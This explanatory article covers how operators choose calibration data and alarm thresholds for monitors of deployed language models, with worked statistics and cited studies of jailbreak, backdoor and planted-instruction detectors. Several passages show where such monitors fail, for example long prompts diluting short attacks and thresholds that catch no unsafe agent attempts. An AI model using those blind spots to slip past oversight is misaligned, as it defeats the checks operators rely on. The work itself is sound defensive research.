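# Choosing the calibration data for alarm thresholds on deployed language models

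## How a monitor decides what counts as normal

Companies deploy language models, which are programs that generate text, as chat assistants, coding tools and agents that carry out multi-step tasks by calling other software. Operators need a way to notice when a deployed model starts to go wrong. Ordinary software monitoring tracks errors, response times and availability, but a model can pass all three checks while giving wrong answers. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call these silent failures in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 53% of verifiable public incidents as silent failures.

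Operators therefore add another kind of monitor. It computes a number, the monitored score, for each request, response or task, and raises an alarm when the score leaves the range that healthy examples produced. Those examples form the calibration set. The range is called the healthy-operation band, and each end of it is a threshold. The deployment distribution is the mix of requests and conditions in actual use. Because the thresholds come from the calibration set, the choice of examples affects how often the monitor raises false alarms and how often it misses real failures.

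There is little evidence from live systems. In Naveed and colleagues' review, 78 sources presented a monitoring approach or tool, but only nine of them evaluated it in live production and 45 had no formal evaluation. Most of the figures below come from researchers' test sets.

### What a monitor can score

Token entropy is among the easiest scores to compute. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is 0.69 when two tokens have a probability of 50% each, and 0.06 when one has 99% and the other 1%. Commercial services usually return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) summed over the top 20 in *Entropy Sentinel*. On mathematics and science questions, wrong answers tended to have higher entropy than right ones, although the most useful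 summary of an answer's token entropies (the maximum, the spread, a low quantile) varied with the model and the test.

Other scores are computed from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer as it processes text. A very simple score is the overall size of the numbers in such a list. Khatri (2026) gives an example in *Undercurrent*, a software library for reading hidden states during live serving, that stops a request when this size reaches 500. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) instead measure how far the change from one layer to the next departs from its usual pattern. They aim to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), instructions that an attacker plants in a document the model reads, and backdoors, which lie dormant until a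 trigger appears.

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples of a model's hidden states. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the system can intervene when that number exceeds a threshold. Probes add little computation, since the model computes its hidden states anyway.

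The usual method in production is a judge, a second language model that rates the output. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro point out that its cost grows with traffic, so operators tend to rate only a small portion of outputs. But cheaper scores can be much weaker. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied the same threshold rules to two scores for mathematical solutions. Near a 30% false alarm target, a separate verifier model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the generating model's own token probabilities caught about half.

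Such scores might reveal equally varied failures. A response can fall into a repetition loop, turn harmful or make unsupported claims, and *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) traces each of these failures to the token where it begins. The model behind a service can also change without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports lasting changes at 8 of 53 monitored services over 23 days. No single score detects every kind of failure. In agent tests reported in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted input, while a statistical monitor caught all the corrupted-input cases.

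### From healthy scores to a threshold

The basic procedure is short. Collect examples of normal operation, score each one, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Then choose α, the share of normal cases that the alarm may flag, and put the threshold at the score with a share α of the examples above it. Statisticians call this the (1 − α) quantile. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write it as

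τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C}),

where C is the calibration set, s(x) the score of example x, and τ the threshold.

With 1,000 healthy responses and a target false alarm rate of 1%, ten scores may lie above the threshold, so the threshold is the 990th score in ascending order. If that score is 2.31, every later response that scores higher raises an alarm. A service that handles 50,000 normal responses a day should then produce about 500 false alarms a day, provided its traffic resembles the calibration set. De Negri and colleagues use an equivalent method. They look for the lowest threshold that keeps the share of healthy validation responses raising an alarm within the target, then hold it fixed on the test data.

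Tied scores can make it impossible to flag exactly the intended share of healthy responses. If a judge gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 and 30 of the 1,000 healthy responses receive the worst one, the operator can flag none of them or at least 3%, but not 1%.

Some scores need a limit at both ends. A model stuck in a loop gives nearly all the probability to each next token, so its entropy falls towards zero, whereas a model that has lost track of its reasoning can show high entropy for long stretches. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes both patterns. To keep the total at 1%, the operator leaves five scores outside each end and sets the limits at the 6th and 995th scores. The low limit is harder to rely on, because low entropy does not distinguish tokens the model is confidently right about from those it is confidently wrong about. When De Negri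 and colleagues inverted the entropy score, so that low entropy counted as suspicious, it warned of coming loops barely more often than random alarms did.

An older rule, from factory control charts, sets the limits at μ ± kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the healthy scores and k is usually 3. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% fall outside these limits, or 27 false alarms in 10,000 samples, according to teaching notes from Auburn University. A 1% false-alarm target needs k ≈ 2.58 if it is split between both ends, or k ≈ 2.33 if it applies only to the upper end. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare tells students that there is nothing special about three; the multiple should depend on how serious each kind of error is.

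This rule is weak because it assumes the scores follow a normal distribution. For an arbitrary distribution, the rule guarantees only that at most 1/k² of the values lie beyond k standard deviations. For k = 3 that is 11%, about forty times the 0.27% expected under a normal distribution. The limits can also fall outside the range of possible scores. If healthy entropy has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the lower three-sigma limit is −0.2. Entropy is never negative, so no loop could cross that limit. The quantile rule avoids both problems because it uses only the order of the scores, but it needs a larger calibration set because a few extreme examples determine the threshold.

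### Two errors, and two versions of the false alarm rate

A false alarm is an alarm on a normal case. A missed anomaly is a real failure that raises no alarm, and the detection rate is the share of real failures that do raise one. Schirmer and colleagues note that false alarms interrupt users and missed anomalies give a false sense of security. For a given score, moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes a detector of wrong answers that, at one threshold, has a detection rate of 56.9% and also flags 29.7% of correct answers. Both figures are calculated from fitted normal curves.

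The quantile rule uses only healthy examples. It therefore sets the false alarm rate and leaves the detection rate wherever it happens to fall, which can be very low. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor on an agent that had read a planted malicious instruction. Its AUROC, the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random normal case, was 0.92. Yet at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. (Gao had set 40 cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the zero is a warning more than a measurement.)

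The 1% in the worked example is a nominal false alarm rate, the share of normal cases that the threshold should flag. The realised rate is the share it actually flags in use, which an operator can measure by applying the fixed threshold to fresh normal cases and counting the alarms. The two rates often differ. In Gao's agent tests, thresholds with a nominal rate of 10% had realised rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Min and colleagues also aimed for 10%, but their realised rates averaged between 12.5% and 15.7% on four models they tested for backdoors.

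### Calibrated probabilities and reference data

The word "calibration" has another common meaning in machine learning. A model's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro use the word this way when they estimate accuracy from entropy. An alarm threshold does not need scores that are calibrated in this sense. If every score doubled, the quantile used as the threshold would double too, and the same responses would raise alarms. Even with calibrated probabilities, the false alarm rate of a rule such as "alarm when the probability of harm exceeds 0.5" is unknown until someone counts how many healthy requests exceed 0.5.

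Calibration data are also easy to confuse with reference data, which are used to build the score. Tehabsim and colleagues keep the two separate in their tests of jailbreak detectors. One detector, MTK, scores a prompt by comparing its hidden states with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. In one setting, a separate group of 200 benign calibration prompts then sets the threshold. Replacing the calibration prompts changes only the threshold, but replacing the reference prompts can change every score, including those of the calibration prompts, so the threshold needs to be set again.

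When clean examples are scarce, the same ones may have to be used both to define the normal pattern and to set the threshold. Min and colleagues do this with 200 examples. An example that helped define the pattern sits closer to it than a new one would, so its score is too low. The threshold is then also too low, and false alarms increase. To correct for this, they score each example against a version of the pattern refitted on the other 199. They refit only the last stage, which combines the layers. The averages within each layer still include the example, which may be part of the reason the realised false-alarm rates were above 10%.

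### A complete example: a monitor for agents

Dubey's agent monitor tracks episodes, each an attempt at a task over a series of steps. At each step it reads 43 numbers in three separate channels. Thirty-two encode the text of the step's output, four summarise token uncertainty, and seven record the action's type, its duration, the length of the output and whether an error occurred.

For each channel, a small predictor forecasts the next step's numbers. Dubey fits it only on healthy runs, so it needs no examples of failure. The predictor is an echo-state network, whose internal connections are random and fixed. Only its linear output layer needs fitting, which takes 1.7 seconds. The monitor divides each forecast error by the typical error on other healthy runs, squares the result, and takes the largest value in the channel. It averages this value over several networks to get the step's surprise,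 q.

A slow drift can keep every single step unremarkable. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related point about control charts in its handbook: points can all fall inside the limits and still form a pattern that shows something is wrong. The monitor therefore keeps a running total for each channel,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z(q_t) − κ),

where z(q_t) is the surprise in standard units and κ a fixed allowance. With an allowance of 0.5, say, a step of average surprise leaves the total at zero, while ten steps in a row at one unit above average bring it to 5.

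The monitored score is the largest of the three totals, because averaging all 43 numbers would dilute a disturbance that showed up only in the four that measure token uncertainty. This choice matters more than the type of network. When Dubey scored a different trained network the same way, it overtook the echo-state version.

To set the threshold, Dubey takes another group of healthy validation episodes, records each one's highest score, and uses a high quantile of these peaks. With a 5% false-alarm budget and 200 episodes, ten peaks would lie above the threshold. Using peaks applies the budget to whole episodes, which matters because a thirty-step episode has thirty chances to cross the threshold. The validation episodes are the calibration set, and the healthy runs used for the predictor and the error scale are reference data.

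On real agent runs, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of looping episodes, depending on the collection, but at most 20% of episodes where the agent had retrieved the wrong document. A wrong but plausible number does not affect any of the channels, so no threshold on this score would detect it.

### The assumption behind the threshold

All of these rules assume that future normal cases will resemble the calibration cases. The formal version of this assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling a new normal case in among the calibration cases would not change the probabilities. A new score is then equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 places around 1,000 sorted scores. Eleven of those places are above the 990th score, so a threshold set there gives an average false-alarm rate of 11/1,001, or just under 1.1%. Moving the threshold to the 991st score brings the average below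 1%, and a correction that Schirmer and colleagues use has this effect. The result holds for continuous scores with any distribution, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases.

For deployed language models, it is a strong assumption that live traffic will resemble the calibration data. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists reasons to doubt it: users adapt to earlier responses, the documents a model retrieves change, tools create feedback loops, and developers update the model. The calibration set may also have differed from real traffic from the start, in the kinds of requests it contains or their proportions.

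Dubey tested a monitor in a case where the assumption fails badly. It was set up on agents running one open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and then used on agents running another, Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks and tools. It raised alarms on 75% of healthy episodes, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. When it was set up again on healthy Llama runs, its AUROC rose to 0.885. Dubey attributes the failure to calibration, but AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the improvement must have come from rebuilding the score with new reference data. Raising the threshold alone would have reduced the false alarms, but the monitor would still have barely distinguished failing agents from healthy ones.

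## How the mix of examples sets the width of the band

Most deployed models serve several kinds of use, and normal scores can differ widely between them. A story leaves many good choices for the next word and a line of code usually leaves few, so the normal range of token entropy is probably different for the two. A traffic group is a recognisable kind of use with its own distribution of normal scores. When a calibration set pools several groups, its scores form a mixture distribution, and the limits depend on each group's share of the set as well as on its scores.

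An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Healthy chat responses score 0 on average, coding responses 1.5 and creative writing 4. Scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The service receives 70% chat, 30% coding and no creative writing. The monitor has one upper limit, and the operator wants it to flag 1% of healthy responses. The failure it needs to catch raises the average chat score from 0 to 4 and leaves the standard deviation at 1, so faulty chat responses have the same score distribution as healthy creative writing.

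### The false alarm rate of a mixture

Each normal response belongs to one group, so the overall false alarm rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by how common each group is in deployment:

false alarm rate = Σ w_g · P(S_g > τ),

where w_g is the share of group g in live traffic, S_g a normal score from that group, and τ the threshold. The calibration set affects this sum only through τ.

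If the operator calibrates on chat alone, the limit is 2.33, the 99th percentile of N(0,1), and it flags 1% of chat responses as intended. But coding responses score 1.5 on average, only 0.83 below the limit, so 20.4% of them exceed it. The overall rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20.4%, or 6.8%, nearly seven times the target. The limit detects faulty chat responses well, flagging 95% of them.

### The quantile of a mixture

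Now suppose the calibration set has the same mix as deployment. Averaging the two groups' own 1% limits by share, 2.33 for chat and 3.83 for coding, gives a limit of 2.78, which is too low because the monitor would flag 3.2% of normal traffic. Lowering coding's limit by about one unit raises its false alarm rate from 1% to 10%, while raising chat's limit can reduce its rate by at most 1 percentage point, because that rate was only 1% to begin with.

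Bernard and Vanduffel (2014), in *Quantile of a Mixture*, give the correct rule, which they developed for estimating extreme financial losses. If two groups have shares q and 1 − q and distribution functions F and G, the share of the mixture at or below x is

F_S(x) = qF(x) + (1 − q)G(x).

To find the quantile at level p, look for two levels, a for the first group and b for the second, that satisfy qa + (1 − q)b = p and at which the two groups' own quantiles are equal. That common value is the quantile of the mixture. In other words, the levels average to p, and the group quantiles themselves do not enter as an average. (Scores with gaps or ties, such as a judge's whole-number ratings, may have no common value. The theorem then picks a pair of levels and takes the larger of the two quantiles.)

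In the example, the common value is 3.35. 99.96% of chat scores and 96.76% of coding scores fall below it, so the share of all scores below it is 0.7 × 99.96% + 0.3 × 96.76% = 99%. The realised false alarm rate is therefore 1%, as intended, and the detection rate is 74%. The chat-only limit has a detection rate 21 percentage points higher, but it flags a fifth of coding requests.

Including both groups is not enough if their proportions are wrong. With a calibration set of 90% chat and 10% coding, the limit would be 2.89 and the realised false alarm rate would be 2.6%.

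### Why the highest-scoring group controls the upper limit

An operator who wants good coverage might instead collect equal numbers of chat, coding and creative examples. Practically no chat or coding responses score near the top of the creative range, so the 1% of examples above the limit are practically all creative. Creative examples make up a third of the set, so 3% of them must exceed the limit, which puts it at the 97th percentile of N(4,1), or 5.88. In deployment, where there is no creative writing, the monitor raises about two false alarms per million normal responses and detects 3% of the faulty ones.

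More generally, let w be the share of the highest-scoring group in the calibration set, and α the share of the set that may exceed the limit. If the other groups have almost no scores that high, then

P(S_top > τ) ≈ α / w.

A minority can therefore determine the limit if its share is well above α. If creative writing makes up 5% of the calibration set and the rest keeps the 70:30 split between chat and coding, the limit rises from 3.35 to 4.85 and detection falls from 74% to 20%. With 10% creative writing, the limit is 5.28 and detection is 10%. Even a 1% share raises the limit to 3.73 and lowers detection to 61%.

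No more than a share α of the whole calibration set can lie above the limit. If the top group makes up a share w of the set, at most α/w of that group can lie above the limit, whatever the shape of its distribution. In this example, faulty chat has the same scores as healthy creative writing, so the monitor can detect at most α/w of faulty chat. A larger calibration set with the same proportions would not raise this maximum.

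### What a 1% pooled rate hides

The 1% false alarm rate on the deployment mix is an average over chat and coding. The limit of 3.35 flags 0.04% of chat and 3.2% of coding, about 80 times the chat rate. Of every 500 false alarms, about 486 fall on coding users and 14 on chat users.

| Calibration set | Upper limit | Chat flagged | Coding flagged | All normal traffic flagged | Faulty chat detected |
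|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 2.33 | 1.0% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 95% |
| 70% chat, 30% coding | 3.35 | 0.04% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 74% |
| Equal thirds | 5.88 | under 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0002% | 3% |

Under the pooled threshold, coding users see three times the false alarms the operator intended, and chat users get less protection than they could. A limit of 2.33 for chat would catch 95% of the failures while flagging only 1% of healthy chat. No single threshold suits both groups, which is the case for giving each its own.

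The pooled false alarm rate also holds only if the mix of traffic stays the same. If coding grew from 30% to 60% of requests, the rate would double to 2%, even though the model and the scores within each group had not changed.

### What pooling does to the standard deviation

Limits of the form μ + kσ respond to composition in another way. Take a response from group g, whose mean is μ_g, and let μ be the mean of the whole set. Its distance from the overall mean has two parts:

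S − μ = (S − μ_g) + (μ_g − μ).

Square both sides and average over the set. The cross term disappears, because S − μ_g averages zero within each group, and what remains is the law of total variance:

σ² = Σ w_g σ_g² + Σ w_g (μ_g − μ)².

Here w_g is group g's share of the calibration set. The first sum is the average spread within groups, and the second is the spread between the group means.

For the equal-thirds set, the overall mean is 1.83 and the within-group variance is 1. The group means lie 1.83, 0.33 and 2.17 away from the overall mean, so the between-group variance is (3.36 + 0.11 + 4.69)/3, or 2.72. The total variance is 3.72, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the differences between group means. The standard deviation is 1.93, almost twice that of any single group.

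The three-standard-deviation limit is then 1.83 + 3 × 1.93, or about 7.6, and roughly one faulty chat response in 7,000 exceeds it. Comparing this with the quantile limit of 5.88 is a little unfair, because three standard deviations implies a stricter target than 1%. For a 1% target, the limit is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, or 6.32, and about 1% of the failures are detected. So most of the gap between 5.88 and 7.6 comes from the stricter target, and the remaining 0.44 comes from treating a three-humped distribution as normal.

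The standard-deviation rule can set a pooled limit above every group's own limit, which a quantile rule cannot do. On their own, chat, coding and creative writing would have three-standard-deviation limits of 3, 4.5 and 7, but the pooled limit is 7.6. With the quantile rule, no group has more than 1% of its scores above the highest of the groups' own 1% limits, so the mixture doesn't either, and the pooled limit must be at or below that point. The standard-deviation rule does less harm when the groups are close together. For the deployment mix of chat and coding, the 2.33 multiple gives a limit of 3.27 and a false alarm rate of 1.2%.

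### Position matters as well as width

A single upper limit can be too low or too high for the traffic as a whole, but a band has two limits, so one can be too low while the other is too high.

If the operator allows 0.5% of normal scores beyond each end, a band calibrated on the deployment mix runs from −2.45 to 3.64. The upper limit is higher than before because half the allowance now goes to the lower end. This band flags 1% of normal responses and catches 64% of faulty chat responses. If the calibration set is instead half coding and half creative writing, perhaps because the examples came from a test suite that covers those two uses, the band runs from −0.83 to 6.33. It is about one unit wider than the correct band, yet it flags 14.6% of normal traffic, because a fifth of normal chat responses score below −0.83, and it catches only 1% of faulty chat responses.

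That set lacks chat but includes creative writing that the service never receives. Adding a safety margin at both ends of the band would reduce the false alarms, but the alarm would miss even more failures. Changing which groups are in the set would fix both problems by moving the band.

Two bands of the same width can also perform very differently. Calibrating on chat alone gives a band from −2.58 to 2.58, and calibrating on creative writing alone gives one from 1.42 to 6.58. Both are 5.15 wide. In deployment, the chat band flags 4.9% of normal responses and catches 92% of the failures, while the creative-writing band flags 79% of normal responses and catches 1% of the failures.

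### Rational subgroups and stratification in factories

Factory engineers face the same problem when they decide whether variation in a product points to a fault. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) advised them to first divide the measurements into "rational subgroups", sets that probably share the same causes of variation, and estimate the normal spread from the variation within them. Shewhart compared this estimate with the standard deviation of all the data, which is larger on average if the subgroups differ. Limits based on the larger figure detect trouble less often.

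One of the book's examples uses 204 measurements of insulation resistance, which Shewhart divided into groups of four in the order they were taken. The standard deviation of the whole set was 465.21, but the estimate from within the groups was 328.26. Squaring both figures shows that about half the total variance came from changes between groups. Limits based on the whole-set figure would have been 42% wider. The narrower limits indicated that something was wrong with the process, and engineers later found the causes and removed them. Shewhart recommended small groups in time order when, as here, nothing else was known that could guide the grouping. He pointed out that the method is useless if nobody has recorded the order.

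If each sample systematically includes items from two or more different distributions, the points on the chart vary very little compared with the width of the limits. Western Electric's *Statistical Quality Control Handbook* (1956) calls this pattern stratification. Western Electric's test for it is 15 or more points in a row within one standard deviation of the centre line. In a healthy process with normally distributed points, any given 15 consecutive points have about a 0.3% chance of all falling that close. The documentation for the statistics package SAS notes that stratification can also mean labelling the points on a chart by machine or operator, which helps an engineer trace a cause.

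Sutherland (2005), in *Lecture # 23*, from a university course on quality engineering, describes four machines that each produce parts with a standard deviation of 1 but are centred on different values. An inspector who takes one part from every machine finds a range of about 6 within each sample. The usual conversion from range to standard deviation gives about 3, so the limits are three times too wide. Keller (2019), in *How to Statistically Control the Process*, describes the same mistake on a bottling line, where each sample contains one bottle from every filling head. All the points fall close to the centre line, so the process looks very stable. Because the differences between filling heads are a poor guide to how the process will vary over time, Keller suggests charting each head separately or basing the limits on how much the average of all heads changes from one sample to the next.

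Using the equal-thirds calibration set repeats this mistake, since it takes a fixed quota from each group and treats the differences between groups as ordinary variation. The factory test for stratification would not reveal the problem, because it relies on averages that stay close to the centre when every sample contains the same mix of streams, whereas a language-model monitor usually scores one response at a time. With the three-standard-deviation limits from the equal-thirds set, about 66% of normal scores in deployment would lie within one standard deviation of the centre, close to the 68% expected of a healthy chart. The more useful sign is that a monitor with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% hardly ever raises a false alarm.

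The factory remedy also needs some adapting. *Rational Subgrouping* (Wheeler, 2015) explains that the grouping should suit the question the chart is used to answer. Shewhart looked for differences between subgroups because a change in the process was the fault. On a deployed model, a difference between chat and coding is usually legitimate. If the operator used the within-group standard deviation of 1 to set a single limit 2.33 above the overall mean of 0.45, the limit would be 2.78, and 3.2% of normal traffic would exceed it. The smaller spread is only appropriate when each group also has its own centre.

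*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) compares the two arrangements directly, using a simulated chemical plant that makes two liquid products in three different ratios. Both versions scored sensor readings with autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it, so that unusual readings produce large errors. One version trained a single network on all three operating modes and used the 95th percentile of the pooled errors as its limit. The other had a separate network and 95th-percentile limit for each mode. In stress tests that represented attacks on the plant, the pooled version missed the deviation in 77.8% of scenarios, and the separate version missed none.

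Islam and Carden found, though, that the two performed comparably on the standard detection measures, so the harm from pooling depended heavily on the kind of anomaly. The stress tests used data from switches between operating modes, the kind of deviation that a model trained on every mode is most likely to accept. The comparison supports the general warning about pooling, but because it changed the network and the threshold together, it cannot show how much of the loss came from the threshold.

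## Why narrow calibration data cause false alarms

A narrow calibration set lacks kinds of normal variation that the model meets in deployment. The threshold keeps its nominal rate on the kinds of cases in the set, but nothing controls how often it flags the others. Let u be the share of normal traffic that the set leaves out, α the share of covered cases that the threshold flags, and β the share of missing cases that it flags. Weighting the two rates by their shares of traffic, as before, gives

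realised false alarm rate = α + u(β − α).

If the calibration data leave out a tenth of normal traffic, and 40% of that tenth crosses a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the actual false alarm rate is 4.9%. About four in five of those false alarms come from the omitted tenth.

The false-alarm rate rises above the target only if β is larger than α, so the effect depends on how the missing cases score as well as how many there are. In the three-group example, leaving out coding raised the rate to 6.8%, but leaving out chat would have lowered it to 0.3%, because healthy chat scores lower than healthy coding. A calibration set can therefore be badly incomplete and still produce few false alarms. Researchers have measured the effects of gaps in style and topic, in length, and in the number of templates or runs behind the examples.

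### Style and topic

Curated instructions are a convenient source of benign prompts, but real users write differently. Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well thresholds set on curated instructions transfer to real users' prompts, using four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and five jailbreak detectors. MTK compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 1,600 reference prompts. A linear probe learns to separate the benign and malicious halves of the same 1,600. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. These gradients describe how training on a prompt would change the model. HiddenDetect checks the hidden states for signals linked to refusal. Windowed perplexity measures how improbable each stretch of the prompt's text is, without using the model's internals.

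For each of the 20 detector-model pairs, they set a threshold on 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction dataset, aiming for 5% false alarms. They then applied it to 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of messages that real users sent to chatbots. The table gives the share of benign ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
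|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's realised false-alarm rates were 2.3 to 5.4 times the 5% target. At the highest rate, a service with 50,000 normal requests a day would get 13,600 false alarms instead of 2,500. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 pairs exceeded 5%. The thresholds did work on data similar to the calibration data. On Dolly prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues had held back, MTK's rate on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%.

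A threshold set from only 200 examples can miss its target by chance, so Tehabsim and colleagues checked whether that explained the excess false alarms. They calculated that chance alone could plausibly raise the false alarm rate of a 5% threshold to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 ToxicChat rates are higher than that. They also recalibrated MTK on subsets of ToxicChat no larger than the Dolly set. The false alarm rate stayed below the rate from the Dolly threshold, so the source of the examples mattered more than their number.

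WildChat's benign labels come from an automatic process, so some of the "benign" prompts may really have been attacks, in which case the alarms were correct. But removing the prompts with explicit jailbreak markers changed the alarm rates very little.

A third explanation is harder to rule out for two of the detectors, MTK and the linear probe, which each had 300 other Dolly prompts in their benign reference data. Dolly prompts may score low on these detectors partly because the detectors were built on similar prompts, and low calibration scores produce a low threshold. This cannot fully explain the false alarms, since windowed perplexity uses no such reference prompts and still flagged 12.2% to 17.4% of ToxicChat. But drawing reference and calibration data from the same narrow source can make the mismatch worse, even when no prompt appears in both.

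The experiment does not show which feature of real messages raises the scores, because Dolly and ToxicChat differ in topic, phrasing and the users' purposes. Thresholds set on either collection of real messages transferred better to the other collection than the Dolly thresholds did, though the match was not exact.

Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rates back near 5% but lowered detection rates. Switching from the Dolly threshold to a ToxicChat threshold cut the linear probe's average detection rate on Llama-2, across twelve families of attack, from 95.4% to 70.5%. The rate fell from 76.5% to 40.3% for the same kind of probe on Vicuna, and from 75.4% to 35.0% for GradSafe on Mistral. The scores had not changed, so the detectors were no worse at ranking attacks above benign prompts. The higher detection rates had come with false alarm rates of 16% to 30% on real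 traffic, which did not show up in the Dolly test data.

A very small change in the threshold sometimes accounts for most of a monitor's apparent success. With MTK on Llama-2, detection of one attack family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the realised false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A calibration set that puts the threshold slightly too low can therefore make a monitor appear to catch every attack in such a family.

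### Length

A prompt's length can change its score even when the request stays the same. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their Gemini probes on short prompts and then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

They did not aim for a nominal false alarm rate. For each probe they chose the threshold τ that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data,

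L(τ) = Σ wᵢ eᵢ(τ) / Σ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i. The weight was 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on benign security questions that resemble attacks. Ordinary traffic has the largest weight because real attacks are very rare, and the team was willing to flag some borderline security questions.

The validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so long prompts had no influence on the choice of threshold. With these data, the rule reduces to minimising (50F + 5M)/55, where F is the false alarm rate and M is the share of attacks missed. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false alarms reduces missed attacks by more than ten points.

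Kramár and colleagues made the long benign prompts by adding whole code repositories before or after coding requests from the short test set. The comparison is fairly clean because the underlying requests are the same. The short test prompts were all coding requests, while the ordinary validation prompts contained no coding. Despite this change of topic, every probe flagged fewer than 2% of the short prompts. The results on long prompts depended on how the probe combined its token scores into one score for the prompt.

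| How the probe combines token scores | Short benign flagged | Long benign flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 20 maxima | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The probe in the first row gives every token 20 different scores, takes the highest value of each over the whole prompt, and adds them up. A maximum can only stay the same or rise as more tokens arrive. If each token of a benign prompt has a small probability p of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent, then the chance that the maximum of n tokens crosses it is

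1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at one in a million, a 1,000-token prompt raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, and this probe adds several maxima together, so the formula gives only the direction of the effect. But it explains how a probe can work well on short benign traffic and still flag four fifths of long benign traffic.

An average has the opposite problem, because a long prompt dilutes a short attack. A 100-token attack contributes 10% of the average in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but about 0.01% in one of 900,000, so the longer prompt's score is close to that of the surrounding code. The attention probe in the second row gives more weight to tokens that look important, which should reduce the dilution, but hundreds of thousands of other tokens each still receive a little weight. The probe raised no false alarms on long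 benign prompts but missed 87.88% of long attacks. The same gap in the validation data therefore caused false alarms in one probe and missed attacks in another.

A stricter threshold helped the first probe only partly. Kramár and colleagues repeated the selection with a weight of 1 instead of 5 on missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds. Its false alarms on long prompts dropped from 82.14% to 23.40%, still about 170 times the 0.14% rate on short ones. Meanwhile the share of attacks that it missed in a test set of published jailbreaks rose from 7.61% to 57.39%. (The weights also determined which of 100 trained versions of the probe they kept, so the threshold may not account for the whole change.)

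Changing the score to the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens worked better. This keeps distant text from diluting an attack and a single odd token from dominating the result. The probe then flagged 1.23% of long benign prompts and missed 3.03% of long attacks, although it too was developed with only short examples. An attention probe trained on long prompts had rates of 1.17% and 1.34%, respectively, but took 22 times the resources to train. Because most of the probes were also trained on short data, the study measures the effect of short data on both the score and the threshold. Its results cannot show how much long calibration examples alone would have helped.

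A threshold from long texts can also fail on short ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, studied detectors of AI-generated text, where the normal case is human writing and a false alarm labels it as machine-written. This is a related setting, and the scores are averages over tokens, as many entropy scores are. An average of few tokens varies more than an average of many, for the same reason that ten coin tosses depart from half heads more often than 200 do. If the mean score of human text stays the same at every length, a threshold set for a false alarm rate α at n₀ tokens has a rate at n tokens of

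1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and z the point that a share α of a standard normal distribution exceeds. A 1% threshold then flags 5.0% of human texts half as long and 12.2% of those a quarter as long.

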